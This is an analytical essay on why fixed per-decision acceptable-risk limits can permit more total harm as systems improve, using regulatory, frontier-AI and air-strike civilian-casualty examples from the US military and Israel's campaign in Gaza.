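# Fixed Acceptable-Risk Limits and Why They Restrain Less as Systems Improve

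## How a fixed limit can let through more harm as systems improve

An acceptable-risk limit permits an action, product or technology as long as the harm people expect from it stays below a stated level. Aviation authorities set such limits for aircraft, nuclear regulators for reactors, and health agencies for traces of carcinogens in food and air. Some armed forces set them for the civilian deaths they expect from an air strike, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to adopt similar limits for their models. Usually, someone estimates the harm from one proposed decision and approves the decision if the estimate is below the limit.

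A fixed limit on acceptable risk can allow more total harm when the technology it governs improves. Suppose a county lets farmers spray a field if the drift will probably reach no more than ten neighbouring houses. A new nozzle then halves the drift. Drift from each field already being sprayed now reaches fewer houses, but fields closer to the village, where the old nozzle would have reached fifteen or twenty houses, now meet the rule as well. If farmers start spraying those too, the drift may reach more houses across the county than before.

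How often this happens in practice is an empirical question, and the answer differs between fields. Some terms need defining first, because writers on risk use them loosely.

### Terms

Most safety standards define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm above which an action or product may not go ahead, or needs approval from a higher authority. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries. US aviation guidance allows a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries set two limits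 like these. When a risk falls between them, operators must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

A capability threshold is a stated ability of an AI model that triggers required safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice towards a biological weapon. It is used as a proxy for risk because a model's abilities are easier to test than the harm it will cause. But the harm also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to start with a risk threshold, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. Under their proposal, companies would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability threshold and use the risk threshold to inform those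 decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable.

In practice, developers' definitions of severe harm are often not linked to their capability thresholds. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit connection between that definition and the company's thresholds. This may be partly because nobody knows how to estimate AI risk well. The 166 experts who answered *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that reliable methods are lacking.

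A per-decision limit applies separately to each strike, device, model or release, while an aggregate limit applies to the total harm from all decisions in a period, in a place or by a group of actors. A rule can be aggregate in one respect and per-decision in another. American rocket-launch rules used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new rule adds up the dangers within each launch but doesn't limit the number of launches. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers' safety frameworks concentrate on individual risks and often leave out how to add them up.

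Exposure means how much people use a system, counted in strikes, miles, scans, flights or queries. Total harm is harm per unit of exposure multiplied by exposure, so if only harm per unit is limited, total harm can still rise as exposure grows. *Risk Evaluation and the Probability-Threshold Position* (Shrader-Frechette, 1985) cites a calculation based on an estimated core-melt probability of 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. For 150 reactors running for 30 years, or 4,500 reactor-years, that estimate implies a chance of about 1 in 4 that at least one core melts.

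Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, while marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline, meaning the existing system or state of affairs. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. They caution that the added risk should be expressed as a quantity, not a percentage, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks.

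### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

In a hypothetical example, a technology has 1,000 possible uses. With the original system, the expected number of people harmed by each use ranges from 0 to 100, and the uses are spread evenly over that range. The rule allows a use if that number is at most 10. Engineers then improve the system, reducing the expected harm from every use by the same factor.

| Harm per use, relative to the original | Uses allowed | Average harm per allowed use | Total harm | Total harm with no limit |
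|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1/2 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/20 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1/100 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |

With the original system, 100 uses pass and total harm is 500. Halving the harm per use doubles the number of uses that pass, and total harm doubles as well. At a tenth of the original harm per use, all 1,000 uses pass and total harm peaks at 5,000. Further improvement reduces the total because there are no more uses to let in, but the total returns to 500 only after another tenfold improvement, when each use is a hundred times less harmful than it was originally.

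The last column shows that the limit prevents a smaller share of harm as the system improves. At the start, it prevents 99% of the harm that unrestricted use would cause. After the halving it prevents 96%, and at a tenth it prevents none, since even the worst use now complies. An auditor who looked only at approved uses could easily miss this, because their average harm stays at 5 up to the peak and every one of them is within the rule.

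The even spread of uses does a good deal of work in this result, so the general condition is worth having. Let *e* be the harm of a use relative to the original system, so that *e* = 1 at the start and *e* = 0.5 after the halving. Let *T* be the limit. A use with original harm *a* now does harm *e·a*, and it passes if *a* is no greater than *x* = *T/e*. Let *f*(*a*) be the density of possible uses at each level of original harm; in the illustration it is 10 uses per unit of harm from 0 to 100. Total harm is then

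H = e · ∫₀ˣ a·f(a) da

and the derivative of H with respect to *e* is the integral minus *x*²*f*(*x*). Total harm therefore rises with precision (that is, as *e* falls) when

x²f(x) > ∫₀ˣ a·f(a) da

A small improvement has two effects. It slightly reduces the harm of every use that already passed, and the right-hand side measures that reduction. It also raises the cut-off, which lets in a few new uses at the very top of the permitted range, and the left-hand side measures their harm. Suppose the original system improves by 1%. The uses that already pass do 500 of harm in total, so their harm falls by 5. The cut-off rises from 10 to about 10.1, which admits roughly one more use, with a harm of 10. Total harm therefore rises by about 5.

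Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how common the more harmful uses are. If uses with twice the original harm are exactly half as common, the two effects cancel and total harm stays the same. If the number of uses falls faster than that over the whole range, every improvement lowers the total. If it falls more slowly, or not at all as in the illustration, the total rises until few excluded uses remain. A fixed limit can therefore let through more harm as systems improve, but it does not always do so. Predicting the outcome for a real technology would require knowing how many uses are just above the limit, and organisations rarely record the proposals they never made because the rule would have stopped them.

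The illustration also makes three assumptions that may not hold in real cases. First, it assumes that every allowed use happens. After the halving, the original 100 uses do 250 of harm and the 100 new ones would do 750, so the total passes the old figure of 500 only if more than about a third of the new uses go ahead. Second, it assumes that the new uses replace nothing worse. Where people use the better system in place of a more harmful one (substitution), the system's own harm can rise while overall harm falls, which matters a great deal for driverless cars. Third, the table leaves out benefits, and nine hundred extra uses may do enough good to justify 4,500 of extra harm. The arithmetic shows only that compliance with the limit is no evidence that total harm has fallen.

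### Five ways a limit can loosen

A limit can loosen in practice because more uses pass, harder uses pass, finer estimates remove safety margins, the baseline moves, or somebody revises the limit. These causes often occur together, but each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

In the simplest case, a fixed limit lets through more harm because more uses pass it. Exposure grows even though the harm from each use stays within the limit. This can happen without new kinds of use, because a better system is often cheaper and quicker, and people may do much more of what the limit already allowed. The evidence is a count of uses, such as strikes per week, scans per hospital or flights per year.

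As systems improve, the mix of approved uses changes to include harder ones. In the illustration, the newly allowed uses are the ones that would have done the most harm with the old system. A use whose expected harm has fallen to a tenth of the original, which is now 10, may still take place among 100 people, and the estimate holds only if the improvement works on that occasion. When it fails, the harm can be ten times the limit. Two organisations with the same number of approved uses and the same average estimate can therefore run quite different risks of severe harm on a single day.

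More precise estimates can let more harm through a fixed limit even if the system does not change. When officials cannot estimate harm well, they leave a margin. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes a standard example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses food additives that do not cause cancer only if heavy consumers would take in no more than a hundredth of the dose that showed no ill effect in animals. In the earlier illustration, if estimates are good only to within a factor of two, a careful reviewer doubles each one before comparing it with the limit. Only the 50 uses with a true harm of 5 or less then pass, with a total harm of 125. If the estimates become exact, the reviewer has no reason to double them, and 100 uses pass with a total harm of 500, four times as much, although the system and the rule are the same.

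Removing a safety margin is reasonable once the uncertainty it covered is gone. But the margin also limited total harm, and the written rule doesn't show that it has been removed. A more detailed estimate may also be no more accurate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the subjectivity of the process allows them to do so. In frontier AI, there is sometimes little margin to lose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that companies often fail to include the safety margins that regulatory documents call for.

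A limit on marginal risk can let total risk grow because the baseline moves. Suppose a rule lets each new product add one unit of risk over what is already on the market. Ten successive products could each add one unit and pass, raising absolute risk by ten units. The same rule would have stopped the first maker from adding all ten units at once. Koessler and colleagues point out that for AI it remains unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whose. If it also includes models that competitors are about to release, each company can justify acting recklessly by arguing that the others will.

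Revising the limit should be kept separate from the other four. If a commander raises the number of civilian deaths that a junior officer may accept, or a company rewrites its safety policy to permit what it used to forbid, total harm may well rise. But a fixed limit did not cause that rise, because someone decided to change the limit, and could have done so without any improvement in the technology. Better systems may make such a decision easier to defend, but they do not make it mathematically necessary. A historical case therefore supports the argument about fixed limits only if the limit stayed the same while the system changed, and in several of the best-known cases both changed at once.

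### Why regulators use numbers, and what a number leaves out

The history of cancer regulation in the United States largely explains why people rely on numerical limits. As long as toxicologists believed that a poison had some dose below which it did nothing, an agency could keep people under that dose and call them safe. But scientists came to assume, as a precaution, that carcinogens have no such dose. In a 1983 passage quoted in a National Academies volume, John Gibbons said that the policymaker then "must talk about determining acceptable risk", which he thought far more difficult than dealing with no risk.

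The courts pushed in the same direction. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had tried to cut carcinogens as far as technology allowed, without asking whether actual concentrations posed a significant risk. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene standard for that reason. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007) describes the ruling as a strong signal that agencies needed quantitative estimates before deciding which risks justified intervention.

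The best-known limit is a risk of one in a million. In its 1989 rule on benzene emissions, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed to hold the added lifetime risk to about that level for as many people as possible, and to about 1 in 10,000 for somebody who lived near a plant and breathed the highest concentration for 70 years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses one in a million for drugs given to livestock. The statute forbids a cancer-causing compound unless no residue of it turns up in the food, and a numerical limit keeps that ban from becoming stricter each time chemists build a more sensitive instrument. Under the FDA's 1987 regulations, according to a later FDA notice, a detectable residue could count as "no residue" if it was below the one-in-a-million level. The agency has since changed the definition. In the current version of *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds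 Used in Food-Producing Animals*, "no residue" means that the approved test detects none, and the one-in-a-million level determines how sensitive the test must be.

Improvement can tighten or loosen a limit, depending on what the limit measures. A ceiling on estimated harm gets easier to meet as products improve, but better instruments make it harder to comply with a ban on anything they can detect.

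Econlib's *Risk and Safety* traces the one-in-a-million limit to the FDA's search for a number that was essentially zero; nothing in toxicology singles it out. In *The Safety Threshold*, the industrial hygienist Korchevskiy lists other limits on lifetime risk: 1 in 1,000 for OSHA, 1 in 10,000 for the US government's institute for occupational safety research, and 1 in 100,000 for workers under the European Union's chemicals policy. The appeal of such figures is mostly practical. They give industry a predictable target, as the National Academies volume notes, and agencies don't have to wait for science to resolve what happens at very low doses. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. They also call risk thresholds future-proof, because regulators don't have to specify which safety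 measures to use. Thresholds do seem future-proof in that respect, but not in how much harm they allow, at least when the limit applies to each decision separately. In the illustration, the limit stays at 10 while the total harm it permits grows tenfold.

Shrader-Frechette's objection is older and more general. In *Technological risk and small probabilities* (1985), she described the "probability-threshold position", which holds that society should ignore risks below some very small probability, typically a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. She objected that its defenders judge a risk acceptable by its probability alone, when it also matters who bears the risk, whether they agreed to it, and what anybody gains from it. She preferred an earlier proposal that sorted technologies into essential, beneficial and peripheral, and allowed a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000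 and 1 in a million respectively. That proposal gives at least some reason why one risk should be easier to accept than another.

A limit on individual risk also ignores how many people are exposed and how many sources expose them. A one-in-a-million risk to each of 1,000 people near a factory comes to a thousandth of an expected death. The same risk to each of 300 million consumers comes to 300 expected deaths, yet the limit treats the two alike. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, called the problem of many small sources the "contributors dilemma": citizens face many hazards, each allegedly acceptable, which together are clearly unacceptable. She borrowed a story from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes only one bean from each of the hundred bowls,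 which hold a hundred beans apiece. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but all the bowls are empty. A limit of one bean per bandit per bowl would allow the whole second raid, whereas a limit on the total taken from each bowl would not.

She also argued that even when a threshold holds for the average person, children, the elderly and people with earlier exposures to carcinogens face risks above it.

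Defenders of cut-offs can fairly reply that zero risk is impossible and that officials must deal with larger dangers first. Shrader-Frechette accepted much of this. She described regulating every small risk as extraordinarily difficult and expensive, and presented the problem as a dilemma for that reason. Adler went through the main families of moral theory and found none that would lead a fully rational and conscientious official to use a cut-off. Imposing a small risk that benefits nobody is still wrong, and a larger one may be justified if it does enough good. In his view, cut-offs can be defended only as a convenience, because real officials have limited time and a crude rule that saves effort may be worth its mistakes. He added that nobody had a good method for identifying which crude rules meet that test. On that defence, a cut-off is justified only while the effort it saves outweighs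 the harm from its mistakes, and better technology can change that balance even if the cut-off stays the same.

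## Civilian casualty limits in American air strikes

For much of the period from 2001 to 2018, American officers planning air strikes had a limit on how many civilian deaths they could accept without asking a superior. By 2011 they called it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). It is a per-decision limit, meaning officers apply it to each strike separately.

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) determines who must approve a strike. If officers expect more civilian deaths than the NCV allows, the decision passes to a more senior commander, or in some cases to the defense secretary or the president, who may still approve it. The law of war's proportionality rule separately forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) explains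 that no amount of civilian harm makes an attack unlawful in itself, because the test always depends on what the attacker expects to gain. Whether a strike exceeds the NCV therefore does not determine whether it is legal.

### How analysts estimate civilian harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the procedure in detail. A classified edition has since replaced it.

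Before the estimate begins, somebody must identify the target and confirm that the rules of engagement allow attacking it. The analyst then draws a hazard area around the target and looks inside it for homes, schools and other civilian sites. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst usually stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where the hazard area is generally smaller because more restrictions apply to the strike.

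| Level | What the analyst assumes | Restriction if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Almost none |
| 2 | Any guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | A warhead that bursts underground or inside the target | The same, usually with a delayed fuse |
| 5 | The chosen weapon, with a count of the people nearby | The same, and sometimes only by day or only by night |

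A low estimate does not rule out risk, because at the first three levels the hazard area ends where the chance that fragments seriously wound a person standing in the open drops below 10%.

Only at level 5 does the analyst estimate a number of people. Some targets always go to that level, including buildings with both military and civilian uses. For each civilian building or outdoor site in the hazard area, the formula is

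casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The population densities come from regional tables that list, for example, how many people a type of home usually holds by day and by night. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors near the target, it is 1 if any part of their building is in the inner half of the weapon's radius, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the sites, includes any known human shields and rounds up.

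The estimate counts the dead and wounded together, although officers usually describe the NCV in terms of deaths. If the estimate is at or below the NCV, the strike is "5 Low". If only the daytime estimate passes, the analyst marks the target "day attack only". If every estimate is above the NCV, the strike is "5 High" and needs approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that authority.

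The method's compilers build in safety margins by rounding the radii up and, for guided bombs, assuming the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead. But the method leaves out passers-by whom nobody could predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as those from an arms cache. More importantly, the estimate assumes that the target is the right one. A footnote in the manual attributes most incidents of civilian harm to mistaken identification, which the casualty formula doesn't cover.

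### How better bombs bring targets under the same cut-off

Bomb size matters a great deal in this calculation. Defence analyst Conetta (2017) puts the radius of almost total destruction at about 35 metres for a 2,000-pound bomb and 20 metres for a 500-pound one. The military uses different radii, but these are adequate for an illustration that ignores aiming error.

Suppose 60 people are asleep, evenly spread, in a narrow building 50 metres long, whose near end is 15 metres from the aim point. The larger bomb's radius covers 20 metres of the building, or 40% of its length, and so 24 of the people. Because the near end is inside the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor is 1 and the estimate is 24. The smaller bomb's radius covers only 5 metres and 6 people. Because the building is entirely outside the inner half of that radius, the factor is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5, which rounds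 up to 2. With an NCV of 15, a strike on the same target needs higher approval with the larger bomb but not with the smaller one.

Greater accuracy has a similar effect, since the military's radius includes an allowance for error. That allowance combines the distance from the aim point within which 90% of bombs land with the distance the target may be from where intelligence officers place it. The analyst squares the two distances, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. Better guidance therefore helps little if the target's location is poorly known. And because the tables are based on the least accurate guidance for each warhead, a better guidance kit on one bomb doesn't change the radius until somebody revises the table. The larger gains come from replacing unguided bombs with guided ones and heavy warheads with light ones.

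Bombing has become far more accurate since the Second World War. Markham and Schmitt report that during that war, half the bombs from a B-17 could be expected to land within about 3,300 feet of the aim point, and destroying a single point target with high probability took about 9,000 bombs. For an ordinary bomb fitted with a $22,000 satellite-guidance kit, that distance is less than 20 feet.

Planners can use some of the benefit of better accuracy to increase explosive power rather than to reduce civilian harm. According to the manual, moving the aim point away from civilian buildings sometimes allows a larger warhead.

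The extra harm a fixed NCV allows also depends on its value. With an NCV of 15, the arithmetic of a fixed limit applies fairly directly, because better bombs bring more strikes under the limit and many of them may have estimates just under 15. With an NCV of zero, every newly permitted strike has an estimate of zero, so the estimated total stays at zero. Any civilian deaths result from something the estimate missed. The number of deaths depends on how often such errors happen and how many strikes commanders order, and the NCV limits neither.

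### From a limit of 30 to no number at all

By retired Air Force colonel Peter Gersten's account, officers introduced the limit to make strikes easier to approve. He told Defense Daily that proportionality was largely a commander's judgment before September 2001. Armed drones then gave lawyers at distant headquarters a live view of the target and time to argue about it. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance, so that commanders could strike without having to win that argument each time.

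Gersten gave no standing limit for the later war in Afghanistan. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the limit was 30. In the campaign against the Islamic State, which he helped run as a deputy commander, it was zero for most targets until the Obama administration relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

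Higher approval was easy to get in 2015 and 2016. When Gersten needed an NCV of 14 or 15, he asked his superiors, sometimes waking the head of Central Command at night. They agreed "100 times out of 100". The requirement may still have discouraged requests that officers expected to be hard to defend, but commanders clearly ordered some strikes with estimates above zero even when the NCV was zero.

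In 2018 the Pentagon removed the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV) from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that officials had not found it "effective or useful". Critics of the decision saw the NCV as a check on commanders who were far from the people they were bombing. Chris Woods, who then directed the monitoring group Airwars, argued that civilian harm falls when the NCV is low. That is plausible, but he gave no figures, and a low NCV usually comes with other restrictions that could also explain the drop. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the zero limit prolonged the war and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

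The casualty estimate has remained in use after the cut-off ended. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists the same series of instructions and a casualty estimation worksheet among the course materials for analysts. A programme that the Pentagon launched in 2022 took a different approach to reducing harm, calling for planners to map where civilians were in real time and study the risks in more depth before an attack. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Her sources, more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, also said that the administration had broadened the categories of targets and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Lowering that level has much the same effect as raising an NCV, since fewer decisions reach a senior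 officer.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the February 2026 American attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Members of Congress warned that the administration might be breaking the law, according to *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026). By August the Pentagon was facing pressure to restore part of the programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program.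 He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

None of this is the effect of a fixed limit, because officials kept changing the limit. They chose 30, then zero for most targets, then looser rules, then no number. Weapons were improving throughout. The policy changes are well documented, but it is much harder to tell whether better bombs allowed more strikes under any one of those limits.

### Estimates and what investigators found

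By the official count, the campaign against the Islamic State killed few civilians for its size. The American-led coalition counted roughly 35,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2021 and acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, or about one death for every 25 strikes.

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, reporting for the New York Times in 2017, visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and closely studied 103 strikes in three areas. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Three areas may not represent the whole campaign, but sampling alone could hardly explain a gap that large.

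In 2021 Khan published a second investigation, based on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties and on further visits to the sites. The military had blamed mistaken identification in 4% of its cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The Times's findings are closer to the footnote in the 2015 manual than to the military's later reviews.

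These investigations compare official death counts with deaths on the ground, so they don't directly test the estimates analysts made before the strikes. The Pentagon apparently hasn't tested them systematically either. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the military never checked anticipated deaths against actual deaths. It had stopped ground investigations in 2015. He added that in 2003 his team had estimated the population from old census figures. A Pentagon spokesman replied that too many factors affect civilian deaths for statistics on a single estimation tool to be practical. Larry Lewis, who had written a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, because he had seen differences between predicted and actual harm.

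A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how large the difference between estimated and actual civilian deaths can be. An American aircraft dropped a guided bomb of about 500 pounds on two snipers on the second floor of a building. More than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by the Islamic State. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer wrote that the general would have refused if he had known. Accounts conflict on whether anybody had warned of a high risk to civilians. The estimation method also leaves out secondary explosions, so even a careful analyst who knew how many people were in the building could have produced an estimate that was far too low.

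Checking estimates against outcomes would not necessarily make the limit stricter. Defense Daily also published the argument that estimates can be wrong in either direction, and that correcting those that are too high would give commanders more freedom of action. The net effect on the number of strikes depends on which error is more common near the cut-off, which nobody can know without the comparison Lewis wanted.

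### More options for the attacker, and more duties

According to Markham and Schmitt, precision gives an attacker more lawful targets to choose from and permits some attacks that the law would otherwise prohibit, because the expected civilian harm is no longer excessive. The second effect is the legal counterpart of a target's expected civilian casualties falling below the NCV.

But the law also requires more of an attacker with better weapons. If a guided bomb is available and would reduce civilian harm, the attacker may have to use it, unless it has a good military reason to save it for later. If two targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers fewer civilians, if feasible. An air force that can hit separate military targets in a town one by one is not allowed to bomb the whole area as if it were a single target, though a less precise air force sometimes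 is. Markham and Schmitt expect "excessive" harm to be interpreted more strictly as well. They point out that a bomber as accurate as a B-17 would count as indiscriminate today.

A non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) of 15 stays at 15 until somebody changes it, whereas the legal standard can tighten as weapons improve. It is uncertain how quickly the standard tightens in practice, because no court or commander has to put a figure on it. Markham and Schmitt note that the strict limits on civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan came from operational and policy concerns and went well beyond what the law required. Their argument that precision acts as a restraint therefore depends partly on policies that governments can withdraw.

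### Repeated strikes in Mosul

Amos Fox, a doctoral researcher at the University of Reading, argues that precision can increase civilian deaths in another way. In his "precision paradox", a strike hits exactly where the crew aimed it but fails to achieve its purpose. Commanders then order another, and civilian deaths and damage accumulate with each attempt. In March and April 2003, American forces targeted 13 senior Iraqi leaders with guided weapons and killed none of them, while strikes aimed at such leaders killed more than 100 bystanders.

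Fox's main case is the battle for Mosul, from October 2016 to July 2017. Islamic State fighters tunnelled between buildings, so when a bomb destroyed one position, the survivors moved to another nearby and the coalition had to find and strike them again. Fox also blames poor tactics. Coalition aircraft bombed unimportant objects to encourage hesitant Iraqi troops, and fired warning shots over buildings but failed to get people out. A US Army study group found that destroying buildings in Mosul did not necessarily affect the people fighting from them to a comparable degree. The battle destroyed more than 40,000 homes.

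In Fox's mechanism, the same squad of fighters is bombed several times. Unlike a limit that admits more strikes, this requires neither an NCV nor a new kind of acceptable target. A per-decision limit does little to stop it. Suppose an officer may accept 5 expected civilian deaths per strike, and killing one squad takes six strikes on successive buildings, each expected to kill 4 civilians. Every strike is within the limit, but together they are expected to kill 24 civilians. A commander asked at the start to approve 24 deaths for one squad might well have refused.

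The casualty figures for Mosul can't show how much of the harm came from this cycle. Fox reports Pentagon figures of 320 to 1,400 civilian deaths, and estimates from non-governmental organisations of 10,000 to 11,000. The upper Pentagon figure is suspiciously close to the coalition's total for Iraq and Syria over the whole campaign. Fox accepts that public information isn't enough to determine how many deaths each side caused. The Islamic State used human shields and forced civilians into the fighting, and Iraqi ground forces were also attacking. The United States had also relaxed its strike rules around the time the battle began, so Mosul is a particularly poor test of a fixed limit.

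Fox's claim that guided and unguided campaigns cause comparable destruction goes beyond his evidence. He calls his idea a heuristic because most of the relevant data are classified or don't exist, and the battle of Mosul can't be repeated with unguided bombs for comparison. His cases do support the narrower claim that the accuracy of bombs is a poor guide to how many a battle will take.

### Would less precise bombing have killed more?

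Conetta accepts that guided weapons can greatly reduce the harm from a given raid. He estimates that destroying a target now takes about 2% as many weapons as it did in the Vietnam era. But he questions the effect of better targeting on total harm. He asks whether it makes governments readier to go to war, and whether it encourages them to attack targets where strikes are inherently more dangerous to civilians, cancelling out the added safety. He also asks whether it helps an attacker bring down a state so completely that many more people die in the chaos afterwards.

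Conetta answers yes to all three. Since the Cold War, the United States has conducted air campaigns in a dozen countries, none of which threatened its existence. It has dropped more than 70,000 bombs in Afghanistan since 2001 and more than 150,000 in Iraq and Syria. American aircraft have mistakenly hit hospitals, wedding parties and a neutral embassy. Conetta thinks commanders might not have attempted these strikes without undue confidence in their weapons. He estimates that war and chaos have killed 160,000 people in Afghanistan and 300,000 in Iraq.

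The questions are good, but the evidence for the answers is weaker. The number of campaigns may also have grown because the end of the Cold War removed the rival superpower that had made intervention dangerous. A list of mistakes doesn't show that targets became riskier on average, and the death totals include people killed by every side. Still, his second question is about the same change as the NCV example above, in which a better bomb makes a target beside an occupied building acceptable.

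Unguided bombing of the same targets would very probably have killed more people, which is an objection to both Fox and Conetta. Fox cites analysts of the 1991 Gulf War who found that one tonne of guided bombs replaced 12 to 20 tonnes of unguided ones. If the coalition would have bombed Mosul anyway, guided weapons almost certainly saved lives there by substituting for unguided ones. But the objection holds only if commanders would have ordered the same strikes with worse weapons. Under an NCV of zero or 15, they would have needed higher approval for many of those strikes, and might have chosen artillery, a longer siege or no attack.

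A useful study would examine a period when a smaller guided bomb entered service and the NCV did not change. The estimation method is mechanical enough for analysts to recalculate the estimate for each strike as if the old bomb had been used. Strikes that would have been within the NCV with either bomb show how many lives the new one saved. Strikes that would have exceeded it with the old bomb are those the new bomb brought within the NCV, and investigators could count the civilians who died in them. Analysts would also have to allow for the strikes that senior officers would have approved anyway, which according to Gersten was nearly all of those he requested.

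Some of the records for this may exist, since the 2015 manual required analysts to keep the assumptions behind an estimate in an electronic file on each target. Reliable counts of the dead are harder to get because they require investigators on the ground. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that count excluded everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

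## Strike limits and AI-generated targets in Gaza

Israeli officers planning air strikes may risk up to a set number of civilian deaths in one strike without asking a superior, a limit much like the American NCV. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) raised this limit within hours of the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Palestinian armed groups led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostage. Over the next five weeks, the IDF also struck targets in Gaza at two to four times the daily rate of its earlier wars there, partly by using software that proposed people and buildings to bomb. Both changes increased the number of deaths the rules permitted. Raising the limit was a decision to accept more harm, but because the limit applies to each strike separately, a faster supply of targets can increase the total deaths permitted even when the limit stays the same.

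### The orders of October 2023

The best evidence on the limits comes from a December 2024 New York Times investigation. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records, according to The Jerusalem Post. They found that the IDF had authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024) dates the order to 1 p.m. on the day of the attack and puts the previous limits at zero to five, which makes 20 four times the usual maximum. The Jerusalem Post adds that officers could previously risk ten on rare occasions. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. These earlier figures probably differ because the limit depended on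 the target.

The Times also found, according to Common Dreams, that an order of 8 October removed an earlier limit and allowed strikes on military targets to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. But Reuters, in a story ThePrint carried, reported that the military had removed its daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. Most likely, 500 was a limit on the daily total, and the IDF soon lifted it.

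A daily allowance of 500 expected deaths would permit 25 strikes with 20 expected deaths each, or 100 strikes with five each. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, says the IDF reported hitting 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day. If each target had taken one strike with 20 expected deaths, the per-strike limit would have permitted more than 10,700 expected deaths a day, over 21 times the daily allowance.

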